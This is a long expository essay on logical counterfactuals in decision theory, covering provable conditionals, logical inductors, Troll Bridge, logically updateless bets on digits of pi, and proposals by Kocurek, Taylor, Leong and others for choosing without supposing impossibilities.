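In May 2015, a participant in a decision theory workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested a more systematic check, which was to test whether provable conditionals satisfy the axioms that David Galles and Judea Pearl had published in 1998 for counterfactuals in Pearl's diagrams. Those counterfactuals are well understood, and provable conditionals should satisfy the same axioms if they are to serve the same purpose.

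Write Y_x for the value that the variable Y takes when we set X to x by hand, and Y_xw for its value when we also set W to w. Three of the axioms are:

- **Composition:** if W_x = w, then Y_xw = y if and only if Y_x = y. If turning up the thermostat would start the boiler, then starting the boiler by hand as well makes no further difference to the temperature.
- **Effectiveness:** X_x = x. If we set the thermostat to 20 degrees, it is set to 20 degrees.
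- **Reversibility:** if Y_xw = y and W_xy = w, then Y_x = y. If, with X set to x, forcing W to be w makes Y equal y, and forcing Y to be y makes W equal w, then Y equals y without any forcing.

The test replaced "Y_x = y" by □(x → y), where x and y are now sentences and □ is provability in PA. Effectiveness becomes □(x → x), which is trivial. Composition becomes

□(x → w) → (□((x ∧ w) → y) ↔ □(x → y)),

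which is a theorem of GL. If PA proves x → w, it also proves that "x and w" is equivalent to x, so adding w to the antecedent changes nothing.

Reversibility does not hold in general. Suppose Ann and Bob each press a button if and only if the other does. Let x be "The game has begun", y "Ann presses" and w "Bob presses". Given x, each press implies the other, so both premises of reversibility are provable. Yet x does not imply that Ann presses, because both players might refrain. When both premises are provable, the conclusion follows exactly if PA also proves x → (y ∨ w), i.e. that at least one of them presses once the game has begun. (The original write-up gave this condition as necessary in every case, but if one of the premises isn't provable, reversibility holds trivially.)

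The failure may not count against provable conditionals. Galles and Pearl assume that a system of equations has exactly one solution for each setting of the background conditions, but the rules for Ann and Bob have two. One reader of the results suggested that we should expect a loop with several stable states to violate reversibility, even when its parts influence each other causally.

Spurious counterfactuals also satisfy the other two axioms, so the success of those axioms is less encouraging than it looks. If PA proves ¬x, it proves x → y for every y, and all three axioms then hold for x. An agent could therefore satisfy all three while believing that a $10 bill is worth nothing.

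The translation leaves out two features of Pearl's counterfactuals that would have excluded this. First, Y_x is the value of a variable, so it cannot be both $0 and $10, but if PA proves ¬x, it also proves both that x implies a payoff of $0 and that x implies a payoff of $10. Second, an intervention on X deletes the equation that used to determine X, but a proof of x → y may use every theorem of PA, including ¬x if PA proves it.

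## Can probabilities over unproved mathematics supply them?

Once an agent can prove that she won't perform an act, every conditional about that act becomes provable. But while she is deliberating, she has no such proof. She could treat each of her outputs as an open possibility, as a card player treats the top card of a shuffled deck as unknown even though it is already fixed. She would give "F(x) is two-boxing" a probability, say 0.4, and then estimate the probability of an empty box given that sentence. This applies evidential decision theory to the result of a calculation.

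S4 does not forbid assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics. Let A again be "F(x) is two-boxing", for an agent whose function outputs one-boxing. The critic's □¬A means that A could not have been true. To give A a positive probability, the agent only needs not to have ruled A out, which is a much weaker condition than A being possible. For example, someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer.

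If we read □ as "the agent has worked out that", the proof that her counterfactuals are trivial fails in two places. Necessitation would mean that she has worked out every theorem, and K would mean that she has drawn every conclusion that follows from her results. No limited reasoner has done either. For example, she may have accepted the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of F years ago without deriving the value of F(x). Axiom 4 can stay, because it applies only to what she has already worked out, and that does not yet include ¬A.

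The obstacle is that the standard rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, call the underlying assumption logical omniscience. They consider it unrealistic for bets on remote digits of pi and add that it creates contradictions when an agent's environment can contain a description of the agent. The agent therefore needs probabilities that meet some standard but can still give a falsehood a probability above 0 when it has not been disproved.

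### A market in mathematical sentences

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed such a standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it as a stock market. Each sentence of arithmetic is a stock, and its price on day n, between 0 and 1, is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. A slow process of deduction outputs more and more theorems as the days pass. The traders are programs whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from her prices while risking only a limited amount.

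Suppose no quick method predicts whether a remote digit of pi is even. Prices for such digits must then settle near 0.5, because a trader could exploit any lasting bias. When the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price for that digit moves to 0 or 1.

The market also prices combinations of sentences, which gives the conditional probabilities. If "F(x) is two-boxing" costs $0.40 and "F(x) is two-boxing and the box is empty" costs $0.396, the probability of an empty box given two-boxing is 0.396 / 0.40 = 0.99. A trader can bet on that figure by buying one share of the combined sentence for $0.396 and selling 0.99 shares of "F(x) is two-boxing" for the same amount, so the bet costs her nothing up front.

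| Outcome | Her share pays | She owes on the shares she sold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing, box empty | $1 | $0.99 | Gains $0.01 |
| Two-boxing, box full | $0 | $0.99 | Loses $0.99 |
| One-boxing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent plays many rounds and the predictor's program usually returns what hers returns, a trader who notices the pattern can profit until the prices reflect it, so nobody has to draw an arrow from F to the prediction. The agent can then use the 0.99 probability to calculate that two-boxing is worth $11,000, as FDT requires, before she knows what F(x) is.

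### Acts that the agent never takes

The method needs the probability of A to be above zero. Soares and Fallenstein observe that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every act the agent won't take, which leaves the conditional probability undefined. Making the agent uncertain about what it will do can prevent this, but they find that unsatisfactory because a conditional probability can be well defined and still mislead. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes the best act, it has probably been damaged and would pay a good deal to have someone reset it, so the best act looks bad because of what would have caused it.

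Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) identifies a fault that appears even without damage or certainty, again using the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate the expected payoff of each act, and takes the act with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader begins with most of the money in the market. It bets correctly that taking the $5 bill pays $5, and falsely that taking the $10 bill pays less. The agent therefore takes the $5. The bets about the $10 bill are then void, like the one-boxing row of the table, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat them in every later round. The market still meets the definition of a logical inductor, because no trader can profit from correcting an estimate that is never tested.

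A commenter replied that a small change to the inductor handles this example. If its prices are consistent with propositional logic and assign probability 1 to everything already proved, the short proof that the $10 bill pays $10 fixes the price. But the agent would need probabilities mainly when she cannot find such a proof, and in those cases the false estimate can survive. Another commenter suggested giving extra money to traders who bet that every act has some chance of happening. The reply was that the dishonest trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10 bill.

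### Exploring is not choosing

The agent could therefore take each act at random on a small fraction of rounds. Garrabrant shows that an agent which does this eventually takes the $10 bill on all but that small fraction. Random choice is dangerous, however, if some acts are disastrous. Demski remarks in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that such an agent, given a button that destroys the world, would eventually press it.

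It can also measure the wrong thing. The agent may now take the $10 bill either because it judges that option better or because the random step selected it, and the rest of the world may respond differently in each case. Garrabrant illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. The agent receives the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward that grows with the predictor's confidence that it will take the $5.

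Suppose the reward is $1,000 times the predictor's probability that the agent takes the $5 bill, and the agent explores on 1% of rounds. An agent in the habit of taking the $5 gets $5 + $990 = $995. When it explores, it gets $10 + $990 = $1,000, since the predictor did not know that this was an exploring round. The agent learns that the $10 bill is worth $5 more and changes its habit. The predictor then expects it to take the $5 only 1% of the time, and the agent ends up with $10 + $10 = $20 on an ordinary round. The agent had accurate data about what happens when a random step interrupts its usual policy, but it needed to know what would happen if the policy itself were different. Garrabrant says that, for the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that is trying to imitate it.

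### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which he credits mainly to the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, raises a problem that more data does not solve. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll living under it will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10.

The agent has probabilities that respect proofs, so that whatever Peano arithmetic (PA) refutes gets probability 0 and whatever PA proves gets probability 1. It follows three rules in order:

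1. If crossing has probability 0, cross.
2. If not crossing has probability 0, don't cross.
3. Otherwise take the act with the higher expected utility, and don't cross if they are equal.

The first two rules are the chicken rule in probabilistic form, and they keep both conditional probabilities defined. For this agent, the dumb reason is the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of it. PA can now reason as follows:

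1. Suppose PA proves "If the agent crosses, the payoff is −10."
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By line 1, the agent expected −10 from crossing and could have had 0 by staying. So it did not cross for the sake of the payoff, and must have followed the first rule.
4. Then the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves "If the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", then that sentence is true. (From lines 1 to 4.)
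6. If the agent crosses, the payoff is −10. (From line 5, by Löb's theorem.)

PA has proved line 6 without any supposition, so the agent is certain of it and does not cross the bridge. But if PA is consistent, the agent could have crossed for the expected payoff and collected 10.

The result hardly depends on the stakes. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, crossing would be worth the risk unless the chance of an explosion were above 99.99999%. An agent that is unsure whether its own logic is consistent ought to be able to weigh that risk, and most people would put it very low. But this agent doesn't weigh the risk, because it is already certain of the explosion.

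The same problem arises for proof-searching agents. In their version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses anyway. The agent must have found a proof that crossing yields something better, so PA has proved two different utilities for an action the agent actually takes, and PA is inconsistent. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing does yield −10. Löb's theorem again removes the supposition, and PA proves that crossing yields −10. Demski objects to the agents' certainty that the bridge would have exploded. He accepts their refusal to cross, because they cannot prove their own consistency and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

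The chicken rule protects such agents from spurious conditionals by giving them a strange reason to act, and the Troll Bridge proof relies on attributing the crossing to that reason. Without the rule, the spurious conditionals return, and they arise much more often than problems involving trolls.

Exploration doesn't help either, because Demski sees it as a relative of the chicken rule. An agent can perform an act because it has proved that it won't, because the act has probability 0, because the act has a very small probability, or because a random number said so. A troll that punishes exploration can therefore defeat an exploring agent with nearly the same proof. Demski says that an agent using a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each occasion, until one day it finds the proof and never crosses again. (He leaves out the derivation of that case.)

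### Is the agent wrong about the bridge?

Some readers of the post thought the agent was reasoning correctly. One of them explained that the proof-searching version would reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this argument isn't obviously pathological, but compared the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. Demski said that imagining the move is supposed to help her judge it, so she shouldn't assume her own incompetence when she imagines it.

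In the discussion that followed, he conceded that a player who has independent evidence that she makes such moves on her bad days can sensibly expect more mistakes after one. He still objected to a circular inference in which a move looks foolish only because bad moves would follow it, and bad moves would follow only because it looks foolish. The proof-searching agent may escape that objection, because it never takes risks and would have to be malfunctioning to cross. The probabilistic agent does take risks, so it had no prior reason to regard crossing as a sign of malfunction. Its only reason is the proof, which works because the agent would accept it.

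Another commenter distinguished the observer's point of view from the agent's. An observer who has read the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. The agent, when deciding what to do, should set that implication aside and consider only what crossing would cause. Demski accepted the distinction and said this was the problem he had meant, since conditional probability gives the agent the observer's answer.

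Andrew Jacob Sauer objected to line 3 of the proof, which assumes that if PA proves crossing to be bad, the agent expects it to be bad. An agent with limited time might not have found the proof, in which case it could cross because crossing looked worthwhile, and the troll would leave it alone. Demski holds that the agent only has to respect the proofs it can see and to find this one eventually. But a search limited to proofs of a certain length is not the same as provability in PA, and Löb's theorem in its usual form does not apply to it. Andrew Critch has a version for proofs of limited length, and Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the conclusion's proof may have to be than the premise's. Whether Sauer's objection protects a given agent therefore depends on how far the agent searches, and, oddly, a protected agent would lose that protection by thinking for longer.

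### A bet on a digit of pi

So far, the agent has not yet worked out what she will do. The updateless agent faces a harder case, because she knows the mathematical fact and still has to reason about what would happen if it were false. Nesov described this case in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replacing the predictor's coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, he gives her $10,000, provided that she would have paid had it been even.

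Before anyone calculates the digit, odd and even should each get a probability of 0.5, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Suppose she then calculates the digit and finds that it is even. With a coin, she could at least say that the other side might have come up. But the digit could never have been odd, so she could never have won the $10,000, and paying means giving up $100 because of what would have happened if a false statement about pi were true.

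*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a sharper version of the puzzle, due to Wei Dai. The agent will be able to calculate the digit once she hears the offer, but she must choose her decision algorithm beforehand, when she cannot. At that stage she would probably want an algorithm that pays even when it has a proof of the digit. *Notes on Logical Priors* makes the same point with two agents.

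*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* considers a weak agent that has to write the program of a stronger one. The weak agent cannot calculate the digit, so it will want its successor to pay, although the successor may find the digit as obvious as 1 = 1. The post suggests that the successor should inherit a "logical prior" from the weak agent and use it for this offer, but still calculate the digit if someone proposes a straightforward bet on it.

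This policy of choosing by the probabilities one had before doing the mathematics is called *logical updatelessness*. It is easy to state for an agent with a fixed prior over possible worlds, who can keep the prior and consult it again. Garrabrant's second obstacle is that a logical inductor has no such prior. Its later prices do not follow from its early ones by updating, so there is no obvious set of probabilities to return to. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried a related kind of reasoner and concluded that the agent was updateless about which logical theory was true, which is different from being updateless about the results of computations. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a substitute, but it starts by assuming a trustworthy logical counterfactual.

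One could also use the inductor's probabilities from an earlier day. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes this for facts that depend on the agent's decision. In its main example, a driver takes a traveller stranded in the desert to town only if he predicts that she will pay him on arrival. Once in town, she forgets that she is there, because that fact depends on what her algorithm does, and she finds that paying is better. The digit of pi doesn't depend on what she does, so this rule gives her no reason to forget it. The post acknowledges that its version of FDT does not pay in the digit case unless one adds logical updatelessness separately.

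### Which part of the calculation changes?

The predictor also faces a difficulty, which Martín Soto described in a 2023 draft, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. With a coin, he can find out what the agent would do by running her algorithm, telling it that the coin landed heads and watching the result, because the algorithm contains nothing inconsistent with what he tells it. But if the digit is odd and he tells the simulated agent that it is even, she can calculate it, discover that he is wrong and perhaps conclude that she is in a simulation. He would therefore also have to alter her calculation so that it came out even. Soto sees no principled way to identify which part of a computation calculates the digit's parity.

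A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* had already argued that the bet is not well defined once the agent verifies the digit. If the digit is odd, she would have noticed while verifying it, so there is no answer to what she would have done after verifying that it was even. The commenter considered one way around this, asking what she would have done if her verification had malfunctioned.

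Participants in a 2026 LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether that escape works. One proposed treating the recognition of a mathematical fact like any other experience, which might be mistaken. An agent who seems to have found an even digit cannot check the whole calculation at once. For all she knows, the digit is odd and she is the predictor's simulation, with a faulty calculation, in which case her paying earns the real agent $10,000. She can consider this possibility without supposing that an impossible world is real. On the figures above, she should pay if she thinks it more than about 1% likely, since a 1% chance of $10,000 is worth roughly what she stands to lose.

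His opponent raised Soto's difficulty and added that an agent who has to glitch is a poor stand-in for one who reasons well about a different digit. The proposer considered this an implementation problem, because some part of the computation must obviously work out the parity. That is plausible for a short program with one line that computes it. But an agent who checks the digit by two unrelated formulas has no single such part, and a predictor who alters both has begun to change her arithmetic more generally. Careful checking also puts the chance of an honest mistake far below 1%, so she should pay only if she thinks the predictor can fake all her checks. The proposal therefore needs a solution to Soto's problem before it can recommend that a careful agent pay.

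Supposing a mistake also gives the functional agent no reason to one-box in Newcomb's problem. A fault could make her brain produce "two-boxing" although F(x) is one-boxing, but it would leave the predictor's copy intact. The opaque box would then probably be full, and two-boxing would earn her $1,000 more than one-boxing, as it does for a causal theorist. To get FDT's answer, she must suppose the same fault in both her brain and the copy, and she then needs a reason for changing them together. FDT's reason is that both depend on F(x).

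### Counterfactuals or conditionals of uncertainty?

A probability conditional on A describes what the agent should expect if A turns out to be true. The example of the $1 and $100 bills showed that this can differ from what would have happened if A had been true, and the difference remains when the uncertainty is about mathematics. If the predictor looks only at a gene for two-boxing, traders will notice that one-boxing is correlated with a full box, and the market will set the same prices as if the box's contents depended on the choice.

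These conditionals can also become undefined. The conditional about P = NP and internet encryption was supposed to remain meaningful after a proof that P ≠ NP, but the probability that encryption fails given P = NP is undefined once the market's probability for P = NP reaches zero. Using the market's probabilities from an earlier day gives a defined value, but that value depends on which day one picks, and the reasoner also knew less about everything else on that day.

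*Operationalizing FDT* proposes using the probabilities described earlier to find the arrows that FDT's founders had to draw by hand. Statisticians can often narrow down a causal diagram by checking which variables are independent given the values of others. The post would apply the same tests to mathematical sentences whose truth values the reasoner does not yet know. It concedes that several diagrams can fit the same probabilities but predict different results from interventions, and it relies on real diagrams being rich enough to settle most cases. That is a reasonable hope for causes, where experiments can decide between the remaining candidates, but no experiment can change the truth value of a mathematical sentence.

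Demski now distinguishes the two kinds of conditional in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He claims that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones, a bookmaker can offer her bets that she will accept and that are certain to lose her money. So the two should agree in the situations she actually faces, but he holds that she should not calculate her counterfactual expectations from her conditional ones. At the bridge, she might start with a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing. If PA proved that crossing yields −10, her conditional expectation would fall, but her counterfactual one need not, so she would cross for an ordinary reason and the troll would do nothing. Line 3 of the proof then fails, so Löb's theorem cannot be applied, and her conditional expectation stays at 10 as well.

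On this view counterfactuals are subjective, and the task is to find the constraints that rational ones obey. Demski had not constructed a set of constraints that would make the two expectations converge over time without allowing the proof about the bridge again. The most basic constraint he states is that if an act would lead to some result and the agent performs it, the result follows. She can test a counterfactual against this constraint by performing the act, but it doesn't constrain counterfactuals about acts she never performs.

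## Can an agent choose without supposing anything impossible?

In all the methods considered so far, the agent works out what would follow if F(x), the output of one particular function, were different. But to evaluate two-boxing, she only has to imagine that she two-boxes, and many possible people do. Several writers have therefore looked for a supposition that is false but possible. If such a supposition works, she can use the closest-world account unchanged, and the proof that her counterfactuals are trivial does not apply, because its first premise is that the supposition is impossible.

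### A different kind of agent

The simplest suggestion, from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, is that the agent could suppose she is the kind of agent who two-boxes in this problem. Such agents are possible. They may not follow FDT, but Schwarz does not see why that should matter.

Kocurek traces the issue to an ambiguity in the phrase "my decision function". Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 7. "The winning number could have been even" is true if it means that an even number could have won (the *de dicto* reading), and false if it means that 7 could have been even (the *de re* reading). Similarly, "my decision function" refers to F at every possible world on the *de re* reading, but on the *de dicto* reading it refers at each world to whatever function the agent runs there. The agent could have run a function G that outputs two-boxing, so "My decision function outputs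 two-boxing" is false but possible on the *de dicto* reading.

We can apply that reading to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent yesterday and ran whatever function he found, with a 1% chance of error.

1. She supposes that her function, whichever it is, outputs one-boxing. The predictor found a one-boxing function, so the box is 99% likely to be full, and one-boxing is worth $990,000.
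2. She supposes that her function outputs two-boxing. At the worlds she considers, she runs G, the predictor found G, and the box is 99% likely to be empty. Two-boxing is worth $11,000.

She one-boxes, as FDT recommends, and F(x) is one-boxing at every world she considered. Kocurek thinks this reading also gives FDT's answers in the smoking lesion and in Death in Damascus, where Death has written down where he will find the agent tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or make an exhausting journey to Aleppo. She stays, because Death would have foreseen the journey.

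The second step assumed that she already had G when the predictor scanned her. If she had acquired it only this morning, he would have found F, and two-boxing would be worth $991,000. The closest-world account seems to favour the later change, because it preserves more of the actual past. A defender of one-boxing therefore has to stipulate that the supposed change happened before the scan. This is a real disadvantage, but the dispute is now about which possible history to consider rather than which arithmetical truth to suppose false.

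### When the function stays fixed

The impossible supposition returns under a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. An agent satisfies it if she remains certain that her function is F both when she supposes that her function outputs two-boxing and when she supposes that F does. Let M be "My function, whichever it is, outputs two-boxing" and let A again be "F(x) is two-boxing".

1. Under the supposition M, she is certain that her function outputs two-boxing and that her function is F. So she is certain of A.
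2. Under the supposition A, she is certain that F outputs two-boxing and that her function is F. So she is certain of M.
3. If each of two suppositions makes the other certain, they give the same probability to everything. (Kocurek assumes this, and grants that it might fail for some strange suppositions.)
4. So M and A give her the same probabilities.

M is possible and A is not, but this agent needs an account of counterpossibles to evaluate either one.

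Kocurek thinks few people satisfy the condition, because few know which function they run. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would use it whatever it recommended. He also thinks the condition may be reasonable for artificial agents that can read their source code, which are the agents FDT's founders had in mind.

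However, an agent can know its function without holding it fixed under every supposition. Someone who knows that she is in Paris can still ask what she would be doing if she were in Rome. Likewise, a program that has read its own code can know that its function is F and still suppose that it runs G. Schwarz notes that FDT's founders keep the agent certain, under every supposition, that she follows FDT, and he guesses that they have an unstated reason.

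Suppose the two agents in a twin prisoner's dilemma are on opposite sides of the universe and happen to run the same function F, with nothing in their histories connecting them. If one had run a different function, the other would still have run F. So when an agent supposes M, her twin's act stays the same, and she defects for the same reason as a causal agent. Under FDT she cooperates, because she supposes a different output of F itself, which changes both acts. The *de dicto* reading matches FDT only if something connects the two agents, such as a common designer whose program both received, and the supposition extends back to that connection.

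This does not obviously count against the *de dicto* reading. In Schwarz's case *Procreation*, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT had recommended childlessness, his father might have had no children, so FDT recommends that the son have children. If the son instead makes only the contingent supposition that he is the kind of person who stays childless, his father's choice doesn't change, and he can avoid the misery. Anyone who finds FDT's advice here absurd will prefer the contingent supposition, but must then accept that unconnected twins defect.

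### Finding different source code

Jessica Taylor, who argued that logical counterfactuals are incoherent, proposed two replacements for them in 2020. The one she came to prefer explains how an agent can read its own code and still suppose that it runs different code.

In Taylor's example, a robot reads its source code, "A", and then does X. It wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. Doing Y would have required a different policy. One piece of code cannot produce two policies, so the robot would have had different code, say "B", and would have read "B" instead of "A". Taylor thinks the robot went wrong by imagining a different act while keeping the code it remembers reading. She proposes that the code an agent finds depends on its whole policy, including what it will do after it finds the code.

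This requires us to give up the natural assumption that what an agent observes at a given time depends only on what it did earlier. The changes also go further back, because if the robot's code had been "B", its programmers would have written "B", and something must have led them to do so. Taylor expects the explanation to end in something harmless, such as different initial conditions or a different random event. She admits she has not worked out the theory, but she thinks it has better prospects than a theory of logical counterfactuals because it contains no contradiction that further reasoning would expose.

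One reader objected that many programs do Y, and that nothing determines which of them "B" is. Taylor agreed, but added that in most decision problems it makes no difference which one is used. Another reader suggested using the program that is like "A" except that it returns Y in this situation. That keeps the change small, but Taylor noted that such a special case is a stupid way to choose, and that a troll like the one under the bridge could punish a program for having it.

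Abram Demski raised a more serious objection. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a left path that always pays $10 and a right path that always pays $5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it must consider worlds where its programming sends it right despite everything it has learned. Those worlds may be very unlike ours, and there is no reason to expect the right path to pay $5 in them. If going right paid $100 in a tenth of them and $5 in the rest, it would pay $14.50 on average. The robot would then go right and get $5 instead of $10, even though its picture of each option was consistent.

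Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger. If a robot built to maximize money turns right, there are three possible explanations: turning right earns the most money, the robot is maximizing something else, or it isn't a maximizer at all. A logical counterfactual keeps the maximizer's code and has it return "right", which is the first explanation, and she finds that one the hardest to believe. Demski found her proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in his example. He seems right, because the most believable explanation of a foolish act is the wrong one to use for working out what the act would earn. An agent who asks what world would have produced a program like "B" is treating her act as evidence about the world, and Taylor compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion.

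### Doing without counterfactuals

Taylor's other replacement, which she had favoured until shortly before, drops the idea that there is a fact about what would have happened, and keeps only an agent's acts and observations. An agent who is still deliberating does not know which act she will perform, so she can reason with material conditionals, such as "If I take the $10 bill, I get $10." The truth of such a sentence does not depend on any world where an impossible act occurs. She then picks the act with the best guaranteed result. The agents that searched for proofs worked this way, and Taylor acknowledges that spurious counterfactuals threaten her version too.

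Even if somebody fixed that problem, the conditionals would stop being useful once the agent acted. If she takes the $5 bill, a friend might tell her that she would have been $5 richer with the $10 bill. Both know that she did not take the $10 bill, so "If she took the $10 bill, she got $10" is true, but so is "If she took the $10 bill, she got nothing". The friend has no way to say that the first is the relevant one. Taylor describes this as a kind of relativism. An observer with more computing power than the agent may know what she will do before she does. The conditionals are already empty for that observer, who therefore cannot use them to judge whether she is choosing well.

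It also gives the wrong result for anyone attracted to updateless decision theory. Taylor says that this approach leads naturally to timeless decision theory, in which the agent takes her observations into account. In counterfactual mugging, the coin-flip problem where a predictor asks for $100 on heads, such an agent keeps her money once she has seen heads, although before the flip she would have wanted to be someone who pays. Both difficulties helped persuade Taylor to let the source code depend on the policy.

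### Erasing what one knows

Some agents know so much that only one of their options is consistent with what they know. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong proposes removing some of that knowledge until each option is consistent with what remains.

His main example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, who fills the second box only if he foresees that the agent will take it alone on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million can infer that she will one-box, so only one option is consistent with what she sees. Leong suggests erasing her knowledge of her decision, and with it her knowledge that the box is full. Two consistent stories remain:

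- She is a one-boxer, sees a full box and leaves with $1,000,000.
- She is a two-boxer, sees an empty box and leaves with $1,000.

The first is better, so he endorses one-boxing. He points out that the predictor has to know what a two-boxer would do on seeing the box full to decide whether to fill it, but no two-boxer ever sees it full. Leong answers that the predictor can run the two-boxer's program on an input that represents a full box. The input exists even if the situation it represents could never arise.

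We can also erase too much information about the agent. In another of Leong's cases, one-boxers then choose between an extra $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers choose between an extra $0 and $10 million. If we forget that the agent likes money, a two-boxer might leave with either $1,000 or $10,001,000, so two-boxing has no definite value. Leong avoids this by comparing whole policies that cover every choice. The best one-boxing policy earns $1,002,000 and the best two-boxing policy earns $10,001,000, so the agent should take both boxes in this case.

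He also applies the idea to functions. We find a function similar to F that outputs two-boxing, and put it in place of F in every process that depends on F. We don't have to suppose that F itself outputs two-boxing, so this requires no false arithmetic. But we have to know which processes depend on F, and FDT's founders faced the same question when they drew the arrows in their graphs. Replacing the function in a distant twin leads to cooperation, leaving the twin alone leads to defection, and both scenarios are consistent.

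The same difficulty arises when we decide what to erase. Suppose the predictor is only 99% accurate. An agent who sees the million can take either option without contradicting anything she knows. If we erase only what we must to make her options consistent, we erase nothing, and two-boxing earns $1,001,000 against $1,000,000. If we erase the contents of the box anyway, two-boxing is worth about $11,000 and one-boxing about $990,000. So consistency does not tell us whether to erase the contents, and the decision depends on whether we do.

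A critic of the proposal complained that forgetting has too many adjustable parameters to simplify the original problem much. Leong replied that his account was at an early stage, and that consistent scenarios would at least be easier to justify than inconsistent ones. He was mainly trying to explain how an outside observer should judge a decision, whereas his critic wanted to know how an agent with all the information should make it.

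The critic illustrated the agent's problem with a dinner. A perfect predictor serves you only meals that he foresees you will eat. When he brings something you dislike, you can infer that you will eat it, yet you would be better off being someone who refuses, because then he would not have cooked it. So it makes sense to ask what you should do in a situation that your choice would rule out. Leong could accept this by again considering programs and their inputs. A program that answers "refuse" to the input "bad meal" is possible, although the predictor would never serve it one.

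### Acts as evidence about the universe

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developed a mathematical theory of agents who form beliefs about themselves as well as their surroundings. Each hypothesis describes a *universe* that includes both. When an agent considers an act, she treats it as evidence about which universe she is in. If every hypothesis is deterministic, supposing an act rules out every universe in which she does something else. So when she supposes an act that has probability zero in one universe, she concludes that she lives in a different one. The paper describes such agents as behaving as if their acts decided which universe they live in.

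This resembles Taylor's second proposal, since a different act goes with a different world and nobody has to change a fixed program's output. But Taylor wanted to say what the world would have been like under another policy. Meulemans and colleagues say they adopt a form of evidential decision theory, and their agents use ordinary conditional probabilities. They set FDT aside as hard to formalize in their setting. They therefore do not supply a counterfactual. In a universe where smokers have a lesion, their agents would be misled in the usual way unless further evidence removed the correlation.

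Conditioning on an act with probability zero still means dividing by zero, and Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that further thought will not help the agent. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a "grain of uncertainty": the agent's overall beliefs must give every possible history a positive probability. One way to do this is to include a universe where everything happens at random.

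Suppose an agent facing her twin gives probability 0.99 to a universe where both defect and 0.01 to a random universe where each tosses a fair coin. If she supposes that she cooperates, she must be in the random universe, where her twin cooperates half the time, so cooperation is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Defection leaves a small chance that the twin cooperates, so it is worth about 1.005, and she defects. Her figure for cooperation is well defined, but it comes entirely from a universe that she included to prevent division by zero. If she had given some weight to a universe where both cooperate, she could have chosen to cooperate. And since she never cooperates, she never finds out whether the figure was right. Meulemans and colleagues make a similar point about conventional agents, who can hold false beliefs about what follows an act they never perform, because no observation corrects them.

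### Does every chooser suppose the impossible?

Nate Soares thinks the search for a possible supposition is misguided. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argues that any deterministic algorithm has to imagine impossibilities to decide what to do, because it considers several acts and will perform only one. He says all the others are inconsistent given "a sufficiently full formal specification". On his view, decision theories differ only in which impossibilities the agent should imagine, and an agent following causal decision theory imagines the wrong ones, such as escaping from Death.

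He develops the point with an example about a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: if she has no termites and would pay, or if she has termites and would refuse.

| | She would pay on receiving a letter | She would refuse |
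|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Under evidential decision theory, she should pay when the letter arrives, because paying would be evidence that she has no termites. Soares says she should refuse, because paying has no effect on termites and refusing saves $1,000 whenever she has no termites. If she is someone who refuses, then "She has a letter and no termites" is contradictory, yet the predictor has to consider that situation to find out what she would do in it. Soares concludes that agents have the power to decide because they can make bad outcomes contradictory.

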